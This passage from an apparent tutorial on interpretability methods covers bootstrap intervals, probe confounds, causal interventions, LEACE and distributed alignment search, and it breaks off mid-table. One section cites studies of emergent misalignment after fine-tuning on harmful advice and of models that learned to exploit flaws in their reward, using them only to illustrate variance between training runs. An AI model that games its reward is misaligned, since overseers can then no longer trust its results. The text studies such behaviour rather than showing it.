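The residual bootstrap's intervals were too narrow. They missed the true coefficient 10–15% of the time at d/n = 0.3 and about 20% of the time at d/n = 0.5, instead of 5%. Much of the excess arises because a regression with many coefficients fits part of the noise, leaving residuals with only about 1 − d/n times the noise variance. At d/n = 0.5, the standard error is therefore about √0.5 ≈ 0.71 times what it should be, which alone would make the intervals miss about 17% of the time.

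The pairs bootstrap was too conservative, with intervals so wide that they lost most of their power to detect a real effect. A resample contains only about 0.63n distinct examples, so at d/n = 0.5 the regression fitted to it has about 0.79 dimensions per distinct example. Its coefficients vary far more than those of the original regression. El Karoui and Purdom also tried the jackknife, which estimates variance by leaving out one example at a time. They proved that, for least squares with normally distributed inputs, the jackknife overestimates the variance by a factor of 1/(1 − d/n), which is 2 at d/n = 0.5.

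The proposed corrections require assumptions about how the data arose. Liang and Ma (2026), in *Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models*, instead train a diffusion model, a type of generative model, on the examples and draw new examples from it. In their simulations, this generally brought the error rates closer to 5%. Learning only the distribution of the residuals didn't work, because fitting the linear model had already removed part of the noise from them. Smoothing the original examples didn't fix the pairs bootstrap either, so the new examples apparently have to reproduce the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes well.

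Both studies concern unpenalised linear regression with fewer dimensions than examples, and the theory in Liang and Ma covers only least squares. Their error rates don't apply to the probe in the running example, which is a penalised logistic regression with about eight dimensions per example. The studies are still a good reason to distrust a bootstrap interval for one of the probe's weights, but they don't affect the interval for the AUROC of a fixed probe, which involves no refitting.

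A common alternative is to check whether the whole direction stays similar across refits. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of six kinds of moral content, such as care and loyalty, on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. Each probe had 2,048 dimensions and was trained on 64 sentences, in 32 pairs of a moral sentence and a matched neutral one. Reblitz-Richardson drew the pairs with replacement 200 times, refitted the probe each time and measured the cosine between the new direction and the original. An average above 0.8 counted as stable. Most directions in the first six layers fell short, with averages of 0.74 to 0.80, while nearly all in the later layers passed.

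The 0.8 threshold is easier to meet than it looks, because each refit uses many of the same sentences as the original. Suppose the labels are pure noise and the activations are nearly perpendicular to one another after centring, as random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are. The difference of means adds up all 64 activations, with plus or minus signs given by the labels. A resample repeats some of these vectors and omits others, so the cosine between the two sums is about 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. For a classifier with almost no penalty, duplicates make little difference, and the cosine is about √0.63 ≈ 0.80. In both cases, a direction fitted to a fresh training set would have a cosine near zero with the original.

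The proper baseline comes from repeating the bootstrap with labels shuffled within pairs, because real activations aren't random vectors. The moral probes certainly detected a signal, because they classified nearly all held-out sentences correctly. But a cosine of 0.8 across refits doesn't mean another dataset would give a similar direction. *Concept Direction Reliability* instead compared directions from two halves of the data. That test is easier to interpret because the halves share no examples and the cosine without signal is about zero.

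Reblitz-Richardson also computed directions from an independent set of moral vignettes, using differences of means on a larger model with 4,096 dimensions. Their cosines with the original directions were only 0.07 to 0.21. With just five vignettes for each kind of moral content, the new directions must be very noisy, which would lower the cosines even if the two datasets captured the same property. The result is weak evidence either way about how well the directions generalise.

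A direction can be stable across resamples and still track a confound, because every resample contains the same confound. For example, moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether the component the six directions share tracks morality or emotion. More sentence pairs of the same kind would make the directions more stable without answering that question.

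A larger dataset doesn't remove confounds by itself. In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) worked with about 794,000 molecules written as strings of tokens. Their model's activations strongly encoded the length of the string and the number of certain tokens, which correlate with chemical properties. To test how much the probes relied on these confounds, the researchers predicted each property from the confounds alone, subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what remained. If the new probe performs much worse than the original, much of the original score came from the confounds.

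The same check works for the earlier length example, in which 80% of long prompts and 20% of short ones led to false answers. With labels of 1 for false answers and 0 for true ones, subtracting these shares gives:

| | False answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| Long prompt | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 |
| Short prompt | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |

The new labels average zero for both long and short prompts, so length no longer predicts them. They are no longer binary, so the researcher would fit a linear regression instead of a logistic one. Adjusting the labels removes only the confounds that she has thought of and measured.

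### The network

A claim about how a kind of training affects models has to account for variation between training runs, because another run with a different random seed could have given a different result. This isn't necessary for a claim about a single released network, such as Llama-3.1-8B.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on harmful advice and measured how far this shifted its answers to unrelated questions. Some of the results are differences between separately trained models. Resampling the test prompts (which the paper calls "probes") shows how such a difference would vary with other prompts, but not with other training runs. Nadaf therefore added a term for the variance between training seeds, estimating it from the conditions with several runs and applying it also to those with only one.

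Variance between runs added little uncertainty in this case. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.2 to 0.3 nats (a unit of log-probability), depending on the measure, while the main difference was 12.6 nats, with an interval of 9.3 to 16.0. But resampling prompts could not have shown that the variance between runs was small.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compares misalignment between groups of models that had learned to exploit flaws in their reward. Its main error bars come from resampling evaluation scores pooled across runs, which can understate the variance between runs. A second analysis therefore reduces each run to one score and treats the runs as the examples. With four runs in one condition and five in the other, there are only 126 ways to divide the nine scores, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126 ≈ 0.008, however many test prompts are used. The main comparisons reached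 that minimum, so they held up under the stricter analysis.

### The kind of prompt

If the researcher wrote all 40 test scenarios herself, or generated them from a few templates, the interval describes only prompts from that source, because resampling can only repeat or omit scenarios already in the dataset.

If the data come from several sources, a researcher can resample the sources too, but she needs more than a handful. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models learn to choose between two names, resamples sentence templates first and then examples within each template. Some of its settings have only three templates, so about 1 in 27 resamples (3.7%) draws the lowest-scoring template all three times. The lower end of a 95% interval is the 2.5th percentile, so it mostly reflects that one template. The paper warns about the small number of templates and also reports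 intervals that keep the templates fixed.

A probe's threshold can fail on a new kind of prompt, as happened with the moral probes. Reblitz-Richardson trained them on plain statements and then applied them to short stories about moral dilemmas. The probes for authority and loyalty were close to chance as classifiers. Their directions still distinguished moral from neutral text, since each of the six probes scored the moral text above its matched neutral text in more than 95% of pairs. Typical scores had shifted between statements and stories, so the old threshold no longer separated the two kinds of text.

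If the false-answer probe behaved the same way, its AUROC on a new kind of prompt could stay high while a threshold of 0.5 flagged nearly every prompt or none. The researcher could find out only by collecting such prompts and grading the model's answers.

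## Why can a probe predict a behaviour without having found its cause?

The researcher in the running example could remove nearly all the uncertainty discussed so far by using enough scenarios, training sets and kinds of prompt. She would then know how well her probe predicts false answers, but not whether the activations it reads help produce those answers, because she took all her measurements without intervening on the model.

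### Observing a value and setting it

A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one, because low atmospheric pressure causes both the drop in the reading and the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this example to explain an idea that the philosopher James Woodward and others have developed into a theory. Roughly, if C causes E, then changing C in the right way should change E.

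Intervening on C "in the right way" means changing C independently of the other causes of E, and in a way that can affect E only through C. An experimenter who looks up the pressure and sets a barometer's needle to match breaks the first condition, so the needle will still predict storms even though she set it herself. Giving patients a drug that has no effect breaks the second condition if they recover faster because they expect the drug to work.

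Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, expresses this in notation. He describes a system by a list of equations, each of which computes one variable from its causes. The operation do(h = v) deletes the equation for h, puts the constant v in its place and leaves the other equations alone. This gives two different probabilities:

P(Y | h = v), the probability of Y among cases where h happens to be v

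P(Y | do(h = v)), the probability of Y if h is set to v in every case

The definition suits neural networks well because a network is already a list of equations. In the running example, Y is a false answer and h could be the activation's score along the probe direction. The researcher estimates the first probability from prompts that happen to produce a certain score. To estimate the second, she overwrites the score with that value on every prompt and lets the model continue from there. We call h a cause of Y if setting h to different values changes Y for at least some inputs.

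The prompt influences every later activation as well as the answer, so many activations will predict the answer whether or not they contribute to it. An activation at the last prompt token comes before the answer, so the answer can't have caused it, but the two may still be correlated only because the prompt influences both.

### Three networks with the same data

Three tiny networks each receive an input bit X, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and copy it to two internal units, h₁ and h₂. They differ only in how they compute the output: Y = h₁ in the first, Y = h₂ in the second and Y = h₁ OR h₂ in the third.

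If nobody interferes, X, h₁, h₂ and Y are either all 0 or all 1. The three networks therefore produce identical data, and a probe on h₂ predicts Y perfectly in each. Setting h₂ has different effects:

| Probability that Y = 1 | Y = h₁ | Y = h₂ | Y = h₁ OR h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| When h₂ happens to be 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| When h₂ happens to be 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After setting h₂ to 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| After setting h₂ to 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |

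In the first network, the output still follows X through h₁ when we set h₂, so h₂ is like the barometer. In the second, the output equals whatever we set h₂ to. In the third, setting h₂ to 1 forces the output to 1, but setting it to 0 leaves the output equal to h₁, and so to X. Subtracting the last row from the one above it gives the average causal effect of h₂, which is 0, 1 and ½ in the three networks. The same subtraction for the first two rows gives 1 in all three networks.

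Suppose a researcher records a million undisturbed runs of one of these networks, and the probe on h₂ is right every time. By the rule of three, its accuracy is at least 0.999997 with 95% confidence. But the runs give her no evidence about which of the three networks she has, because all three would have produced the same records.

More data wouldn't help answer the causal question in the running example either. With 4,000 test scenarios instead of 40, the interval for an AUROC of 0.85 would shrink from 0.73–0.97 to about 0.84–0.86, and with enough scenarios its width would approach zero. But however precise her estimate, the AUROC only measures how well the probe predicts behaviour in undisturbed runs.

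Pearl states the general principle that associations alone can't establish a causal claim, even with data on the whole population. A larger sample usually reduces the influence of a Bayesian prior, he notes, but not that of a causal assumption. He calls a causal quantity identifiable, under given assumptions, if it has the same value in any two models that satisfy those assumptions and produce the same data. The three networks produce the same data, but the effect of h₂ differs between them, so that effect isn't identifiable from recorded activations alone.

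Anyone who knew how the units were connected could work out the effect. A language model's weights can be inspected too, but there are billions of them, and nobody can work out a direction's role just by reading them. A researcher can instead set an activation to a chosen value and run the model again on the same prompt. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which tested probes against randomised networks, rightly counts this as an advantage over other sciences. A doctor, for example, can't return a patient to an earlier state to try a different treatment.

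### When removing a cause changes nothing

The third network is an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* of how ablation (here, setting a unit to 0) can mislead. If we ablate only h₁ or only h₂, the output still equals X because the other unit supplies it. A researcher who ablated one unit at a time might conclude that neither matters, although ablating both makes the output 0 for every input.

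A behaviour is overdetermined when several causes are each sufficient to produce it. If ablating a component has no effect, this shows only that the behaviour survives without that component while everything else is intact, so the component may still be one of the causes.

Looking for the simplest explanation doesn't help either. A circuit that keeps only h₁ reproduces every output, and so does one that keeps only h₂. The two circuits are the same size, and swapping h₁ and h₂ leaves the network unchanged, so they are equally simple by any measure.

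A different intervention solves the problem. With X = 0, setting h₂ to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1, which couldn't happen if only h₁ mattered. Setting h₁ to 1 does the same, which couldn't happen if only h₂ mattered. Only the explanation that includes both units predicts all the results.

The right intervention is easy to find with two units. In a language model, a redundant route may operate only on certain prompts, and according to the paper, we don't know in advance which interventions would reveal it. The paper cites a real example of redundancy in language models, the "hydra effect", in which other components make up for an ablated one.

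### Five claims that a good probe can seem to support

When a probe predicts well, a researcher may want to say that the model "represents" or "uses" the labelled property, or that she has found "the direction for" it. These phrases can refer to at least five different claims. A fourth network, Y = h₁ AND h₂, helps separate them. It produces the same undisturbed data as the other three. The last column lists the networks in which each claim is true, where X is the information and h₂ is the direction.

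| Claim | What would refute it | True in |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Inputs with different labels produce the same activations | All four |
| The model uses the information | Removing it everywhere leaves the behaviour unchanged | All four |
| This direction carries the information the model uses | No setting of the direction changes the behaviour on any input | h₂, OR, AND |
| The direction is necessary | The behaviour persists after removing the direction | h₂, AND |
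| The direction is sufficient | Setting the direction fails to produce the behaviour | h₂, OR |

A probe tests only the first of these claims, and a negative result is hard to interpret. If a linear probe scores at chance, the information may still be present in a form the probe can't extract, or the training set may be too small.

It is hard to show that a model doesn't use a piece of information, because the model may hold many copies of it. In the first network, the output depends entirely on X, yet a researcher could delete X from h₂ completely and see no change. To see one, she would have to delete X from h₁ as well. If a deletion leaves some copies in place, unchanged behaviour is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

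A researcher can show that a direction affects a behaviour by finding one input on which a clean intervention changes the behaviour. Showing that the direction has no effect is harder, because she would have to try every intervention setting on every input. In practice, she can conclude only that the settings she tried had no clear effect on the prompts she tested.

In the OR network, setting h₂ to 1 is sufficient for an output of 1 but not necessary, because the network can also produce that output without h₂. In the AND network, h₂ must be 1 for the output to be 1, but that isn't sufficient. So a researcher who only ablates h₂ will miss its role in the OR network. One who only sets h₂ to 1 will miss its role in the AND network, because the output never changes. If X is 0, h₁ is 0 and keeps the output at 0, and if X is 1, h₂ was already 1.

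Both claims also depend on the set of prompts. For example, a direction could be necessary for false answers about history but irrelevant to false answers about arithmetic.

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) could decode from a small Gemma model whether a gambler's losses were already settled, but steering along the decoded direction didn't reliably change the model's bets. This is evidence against using that direction to control the bets, but the model could still be using the information through another direction.

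### A cause that a linear probe misses

A direction can also be a cause without being predictive. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are now independent bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1:

| h₁ | h₂ | Y | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ |

The last column leaves out the probe's offset because it doesn't affect the ranking. If both weights are positive, each of the two positive examples ranks above (0, 0) and below (1, 1), so the probe ranks two of the four pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.5. Other signs change which two pairs are correct but not how many, and weights of zero produce ties that give the same total. No linear probe on these two units can have an AUROC above 0.5, even with unlimited data.

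Yet flipping h₂ changes the output on every input. The average causal effect doesn't show this either, because the output is 1 half of the time whether h₂ is set to 1 or to 0. To see the effect, one has to compare the two outputs for the same input.

This could matter for detecting false answers. Suppose that, for yes-or-no questions, one direction encodes the correct answer and another encodes the answer the model is about to give. The model's answer is false when the two differ, so the label is their exclusive-or. If each is yes half the time and the two are independent, a linear probe on only these two directions will score 0.5, even though they fully determine the label.

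A probe with a hidden layer could solve the problem, and a linear probe at a later layer could too, if the model has by then computed whether the two answers differ and stored the result along a separate direction. A chance-level score from a linear probe at one layer is therefore poor evidence that the activations there play no causal role.

### Properties that the training task didn't need

In the toy networks, a decodable property could be irrelevant to the output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether this also happens in networks trained on real text, by training networks on data in which a property could not help with the task.

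Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They took a dataset of about 393,000 sentence pairs and selected the roughly 70,000 in which the main verb of both sentences was in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so a network couldn't use it to tell the three classes apart. They made similar selections, one in which every subject was singular and another in which every object was. They trained networks on these selections and, for comparison, trained others on equally large samples of the unfiltered data.

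They then froze the networks and trained probes to recover the property from sentences in which it did vary. The table shows the accuracy for one of their four sentence encoders, a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages the results. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Property | Network trained on ordinary data | Network trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
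| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Singular or plural subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Singular or plural object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The other encoders gave similar results. Across all 12 combinations of encoder and property, holding the property constant lowered the probe's accuracy by an average of only 0.8 percentage points, and by 2.6 at most. The probes weren't simply memorising words, because the words that determined the label in the test sentences didn't occur in that role in the probes' training data.

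Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the same encoder's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% on the full dataset. So the property may well have been useful for learning the embeddings, and the networks then inherited it. Similarly, when a language model is trained further to change its behaviour, a probe might detect a property that the model learned in its original training and doesn't use for the new behaviour.

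Inheritance isn't the whole explanation, though. With random embeddings and smaller samples, the tense probe still reached 63.8% after ordinary training and 63.1% after training on past-tense sentences only. Some of this may only reflect how much of its input a network preserves by default, as with the randomised networks discussed earlier.

A second experiment used artificial strings of the letters a and b. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter (a form of the exclusive-or problem). Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings, so its presence had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect whether c was present with accuracy well above chance.

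These networks were much smaller than current language models, and the probes had a hidden layer, so the accuracies aren't those of linear probes. The experiments also don't show whether the networks trained on ordinary data used tense. But they show that a probe can score almost the same whether or not distinguishing the property helps the network with its training task.

### Does decodability make use more likely?

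A good probe score is still some evidence that the network uses the information, because training tends to strengthen what reduces the loss and a network with limited capacity can't keep everything. Ravichander and colleagues found some support for this. When they shrank the encoder for the artificial strings from 600 units to as few as 10, it still did the task about equally well, but the probe became worse at detecting the irrelevant letter.

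How much a good score should change one's mind depends on how often unused properties are decodable too. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that the model uses a property. She expects a good probe score with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.5 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a good score raises the probability of use to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.44

If she also requires the probe to beat a randomised network and a text classifier, fewer unused properties will pass. If the share that passes falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the result is 0.66. These numbers are invented, but they show why good baselines help even someone who cares only about causes, and why passing them still leaves a lot of doubt. The argument from limited capacity is probably weaker for large language models, because their activations have thousands of entries, with plenty of room for information that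 no later computation uses.

Wang and colleagues, who tracked probes through the training of two small Pythia models, provide more direct evidence. For each layer, they computed the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activations. This shows which small changes to the activations would affect the loss most. They then measured what share of the squared gradient fell within the directions that a probe used for a concept, such as part of speech, and compared it with the share expected for the same number of random directions:

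engagement = log₂ (observed share / expected share)

Suppose a probe uses 16 directions in a space of 2,048. Sixteen random directions would capture, on average, 16 / 2,048 ≈ 0.8% of the squared gradient. If the probe's directions capture 3.1%, four times as much, the engagement is 2. Wang and colleagues subtracted the engagement of a control probe trained on random labels for each word, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task. A positive difference means the loss is more sensitive to the concept's directions than to the control probe's.

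In the larger model, 59% of the differences were positive during the first 32 training steps, when most were close to zero. From step 64 onwards, 90% were positive. At least in this model, the directions that make a concept decodable tend to matter for prediction.

A gradient describes how the loss would change if an activation changed slightly, so it is a kind of causal evidence, and stronger than a probe score. But it covers only very small changes, and it doesn't show that the loss is sensitive to these directions because of the concept, since they may also carry other information that the model needs.

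The model's training loss also averages over predictions of every kind of token, and almost any property of a text helps to predict some later word. For example, a model may constantly use tense to choose the next verb, even if tense doesn't affect whether its answers are false.

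## How do interventions test whether a probed representation causes a behaviour?

To test whether her probe direction affects the model's answers, the researcher in the running example can overwrite the activations using the hook that recorded them. She then compares how often the model answers falsely with and without the change.

A change in the model's answers after an intervention isn't enough to show that the probed representation causes the behaviour. Almost any sufficiently large change to an activation affects the output, and some interventions affect it through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. The conclusion a researcher can draw depends on how they changed the activation and what they compared the result with.

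### Steering, ablation and interchange

Let u be the probe direction in the original coordinates, scaled to length 1. The number u·h then measures how far the activation h lies along it. Three common interventions change this number and leave everything perpendicular to u alone:

| Intervention | New activation | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | h + αu | Adding more of the direction is sufficient to change the behaviour |
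| Ablation | h − (u·h)u | The behaviour needs the direction |
| Interchange | h + (u·h* − u·h)u | The direction carries what makes the model treat two inputs differently |

α is the dose and h* is the activation from another input. Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), so u·h = 3. Steering with α = 5 changes h to (8, 4), which raises u·h to 8. Ablation changes h to (3.2, −2.4), which reduces u·h to 0. If u·h* is 10, interchange changes h to (9.2, 5.6), which raises u·h to 10.

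Steering can succeed with a direction that the model hardly uses. Suppose the model relies on a direction v, and the probe direction u has a cosine of 0.1 with it. Steering by α along u also moves the activation by 0.1α along v, so a large enough α will change the behaviour. If the rest of the activation is perpendicular to u, ablating u removes only 0.1² = 1% of the component along v, and the model will probably answer as before. A researcher who checks only that a direction detects and steers a behaviour may therefore wrongly conclude that the model depends on it, so she should also try ablating it.

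Ablating a direction by setting u·h to 0 can be misleading, because 0 isn't always a neutral value. Suppose u·h averages 12 on prompts that lead to false answers and 8 on the others. The later layers never normally receive a value of 0, so the model's behaviour may change because the value is unusual rather than because the information is missing. Replacing u·h with its overall average of 10 avoids this problem.

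Interchange takes the new value from a real run, so the researcher doesn't have to choose how large a change to make. It is a narrower form of activation patching, which replaces a whole activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an example of patching in which a model is run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and one component's activation is saved, then inserted while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for recalling where landmarks are. Interchange along u copies only one number, so it tests a much more specific claim.

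### Removing everything a linear probe can find

Ablating the probe direction may leave plenty of information about the label. In the earlier example with two measurements, x₁ = signal + noise and x₂ = noise, where the signal is ±1 and the noise is ±2. The best probe direction is (1, −1). Projecting it out replaces both measurements with their average, signal/2 + noise, and a new probe on that average still has an AUROC of 0.75.

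Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020 to deal with this. It trains a linear classifier, projects out its direction, trains another on what remains, and repeats until new classifiers do no better than always guessing the most common class. For a label with two values, the result after k rounds is

h′ = h − (u₁·h)u₁ − (u₂·h)u₂ − … − (uₖ·h)uₖ

where uᵢ is the direction from round i. If the behaviour changes, this suggests that the model needed something in the removed directions.

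INLP can remove too much. In the example, the second round projects out (1, 1), which leaves nothing, even though the noise was unrelated to the label. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, criticise INLP for introducing random modifications and consider two replacements.

One of them, least-squares concept erasure, comes from Belrose and colleagues' *LEACE* (2023) and needs no repeated training. Its formula is

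r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

where μ is the average activation. W is a whitening matrix, which transforms the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and have no correlations, and W⁺ reverses this. P projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the label. For a label with two values, there is at most one such direction, and the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − δ × [δᵀS⁺(h − μ)] / [δᵀS⁺δ]

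Here δ is the difference between the two class means, S is the covariance matrix of all the activations and S⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which exists even when S has no inverse. The fraction is a linear discriminant score. LEACE therefore uses the direction that classifies best to calculate how much to subtract, but subtracts it along the difference of means.

In the example, this subtracts x₁ − x₂, which is exactly the signal, from x₁ alone:

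| Edit | Result | AUROC of a new probe | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out (1, −1) | (signal/2 + noise, signal/2 + noise) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Project out (1, 0) | (0, noise) | 0.5 | 5 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 9 |
| LEACE | (noise, noise) | 0.5 | 1 |

LEACE removes the signal and keeps the noise. Projecting out the difference of means, (1, 0), also prevents a linear probe from predicting the label, but it changes the activations five times as much as LEACE does. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a form of erasure used in steering research is the special case of LEACE in which the activations have zero mean and are already white, though real activations usually have neither property.

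*LEACE* proves that after its edit, no linear classifier can do better than a constant prediction on any convex loss, such as the logistic loss. Because the loss is convex, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at that class's mean. If both classes have the same mean, the classifier therefore can't beat a constant. If the means differ, moving the weights slightly along the difference lowers the logistic loss. So an edit hides a label from all linear classifiers exactly when it makes the class means equal. Among all affine edits (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that do this, LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change.

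Information about the label can remain even when the guarantee holds. If an entry is +3 or −3 equally often for positives, and +1 or −1 equally often for negatives, the class means are equal, but a nonlinear layer could recover the label by squaring the entry. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can still be informative as measured by AUROC. For instance, if the positives score 1, 1 and −2 and the negatives all score 0, the means are equal but the AUROC is 6/9 ≈ 0.67.

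The guarantee also applies only to the distribution that the means and covariances came from. With 500 training prompts and 4,096 dimensions, the discriminant fits the training prompts perfectly and new prompts less well, so LEACE would leave some of the difference between classes on the test prompts. Training a fresh probe on edited activations from other prompts would show how much remains.

A later layer may also recover the label from other token positions. Belrose and colleagues therefore tried "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE at every layer in turn. This removes more copies of the information, but the additional edits also increase the risk of damaging something else.

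### Learning the direction from the behaviour

The interventions so far take their directions from labelled activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead looks for directions whose interchange has the desired effect on the output. For k perpendicular directions of length 1, the patched activation is

h + (v₁·h* − v₁·h)v₁ + … + (vₖ·h* − vₖ·h)vₖ

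Gradient descent adjusts the directions until the model behaves as if the chosen property had the value it has in the other input. The network's weights stay fixed. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of patched runs that produce the predicted output.

DAS can find a direction that a probe would miss. But because DAS selects the direction for its effect on behaviour, that direction has to be scored on new inputs, as a probe does.

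Makelov and colleagues used DAS on GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The model normally predicts "Mary", the name that occurs once. Wang and colleagues had already found that some attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to copy the other name. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that carries this position signal. Patching in the activation along that direction from the same prompt with the first two names swapped should make the model predict "John".

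They measured how much each patch reduced the log-odds of the correct name over the wrong one. These log-odds average about 3.5 without intervention. A reduction above 100% means the log-odds favour the wrong name on average.

| What they patched at layer 8 | Reduction in log-odds | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
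| All hidden units of the feed-forward part (MLP) | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP's hidden units | 46.7% | 4.2% |

Oddly, replacing all of the MLP's hidden units slightly helps the model give the correct name, but replacing only their component along a single direction removes almost half of the model's preference for that name.

### A patch through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues explain this with a toy network that takes a number x, computes three hidden units h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries x to the output. The output doesn't depend on h₁, so that unit is causally disconnected. They call h₂ dormant because it is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

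Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that doesn't involve h₃, changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5, even though the patch didn't change h₃, the unit that normally carries the input's effect. The two inputs differ by 4 in the disconnected unit h₁, and the patch added half of that difference to the dormant unit h₂, which affects the output.

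This can happen in a transformer's MLP because many dimensions of its hidden activation don't affect its output. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP ends by multiplying 3,072 hidden units by a matrix to produce 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues split the learned MLP direction into a disconnected part, which lies within those dimensions, and a connected part, which lies outside them. Patching along the disconnected part necessarily had no effect. Patching along the connected part alone reduced the log-odds by 13.5%, compared with 46.7% for the whole direction. They call this an interpretability illusion because most of the effect depended on variation that normally can't reach the output.

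Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They argue that activations will normally vary partly in directions that the next layer ignores, and that a method for studying distributed representations should find such patterns. They also think that flipping only 4.2% of predictions amounts to finding nothing, since their reproduction of the residual stream result flipped about 70%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the log-odds measure because several components usually contribute to a prediction, so three components with a 50% effect each could together reverse it. Even so, a patch that almost never changes the answer is weak evidence for a claim about behaviour.

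Another objection in Wu and colleagues' reply uses the toy network, but it relies on patching along a vector that is too short. They split the direction of h₃ itself in the same way and find that patching along its connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, the direction that everyone agrees is genuine would count as an illusion. However, the patching formula requires a unit vector, and after rescaling the connected part to length 1, the patch gives 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion worse, which seems to be a mistake.

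However, the rescaled test can't single out the supposedly illusory direction in the toy network, which has only one output. Every direction has the same connected part after rescaling, so the illusory direction also passes, with an output of 5. The test is more informative for an MLP with 768 outputs. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden units can give the illusory direction the role of h₃.

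The two groups disagree more about interpretation than about what happened in GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction can change the output, but the result for the whole MLP is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use that direction to carry the position signal. A researcher who patches a single direction should therefore also patch the whole component. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to this problem, which would help the running example, but steering there can still produce activations that never occur naturally.

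### Changing enough without changing too much

An intervention can hide a real effect by leaving part of the target property in place, or create an effect unrelated to the target by altering other properties. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) measured both problems in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* and found that reducing one tends to worsen the other.

Canby and colleagues used test sentences of the form "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the model has to choose between "lock" and "locks". The verb should agree with the subject ("boy"), even if the nearest noun ("keys") has a different number. The interventions targeted the subject's number, and two further probes then measured what had changed. The researchers trained these validation probes on separate sentences in which the numbers of the two nouns were independent.

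*Completeness* is 1 if the validation probe detects exactly the intended result. If an intervention is meant to change singular to plural and the probe then assigns plural a probability of 0.8, completeness is 0.8. If the intervention is meant to erase the property, the probe should assign both values a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 each differ from 0.5 by 0.2, and the largest possible difference is 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

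*Selectivity* is 1 if the other property's probe gives the same probabilities as before, and it falls as they change. (Hewitt and Liang used the same word for something else.) Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into *reliability*, their harmonic mean:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Doing nothing is perfectly selective but has a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0. An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 has a reliability of 0.45.

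The table shows the best reliability of three methods at the final layer. AlterRep uses INLP's directions to push an activation to the other side of the classifier's boundary. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the activation along the gradient of a probe with a hidden layer, so it isn't limited to fixed directions.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
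| INLP | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| AlterRep | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
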